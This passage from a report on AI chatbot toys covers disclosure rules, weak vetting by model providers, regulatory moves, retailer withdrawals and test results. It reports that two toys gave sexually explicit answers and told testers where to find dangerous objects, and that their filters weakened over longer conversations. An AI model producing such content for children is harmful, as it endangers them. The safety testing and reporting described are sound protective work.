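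OpenAI has also made it harder for outsiders to find out which products use its models. Mashable reports that OpenAI no longer lets companies disclose that they use its models without written permission, although another of its policies allows some developers to name the model. Cross objects that this leaves parents and regulators less informed. The restriction could also make enforcement harder, because a tester who finds the same fault in three toys can't easily tell whether they share a model, or which provider to alert.

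### Checks in 2026

There is little public sign that providers tightened their checks on small developers during 2026. WISPIRG's *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (2026), a campaign email from May, still complained of "almost no vetting", though it relied on the March study. The Center for American Progress' *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* had earlier reported that none of the six large AI developers it reviewed had made the changes it recommended six months before to protect against misuse by outside companies.

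Politicians have paid more attention to the toys. In a March letter to the FTC, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) and other signatories supported its investigation of AI companion products and urged it to act against toy companies that deceive or mistreat customers. California is due to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). The pause would apply whichever model a toy used, so companies could not avoid it by switching providers.

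Shops have the same advantage over model providers. PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report, and two of them, the Alilo bunny and a panda from GoLabs, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then moved to stop selling two of the tested toys, toynews-online.biz reports. Child advocacy groups want retailers to stop selling AI toys altogether, according to Carley's *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (2026).

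None of this yet measures whether the toys are getting safer. The two failures among seven toys in 2026 can't be compared with the 2025 results, because PIRG tested different toys, and very few of them. Other testers have used different standards. In its January tests, Common Sense Media (2026), which advises parents on technology, judged more than a quarter of the toys' responses unsuitable for children.

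The Alilo bunny is the most useful comparison with Kumma. It failed PIRG's tests in December 2025, when OpenAI said it was investigating, and failed again in November 2026. No suspension of Alilo seems to have been made public in between. Kumma's maker did lose its access, and within about a month the toy passed when PIRG repeated the questions it had failed. This is consistent with suspensions working, but Kumma also attracted far more publicity, and PIRG's repeat test of it was narrow.
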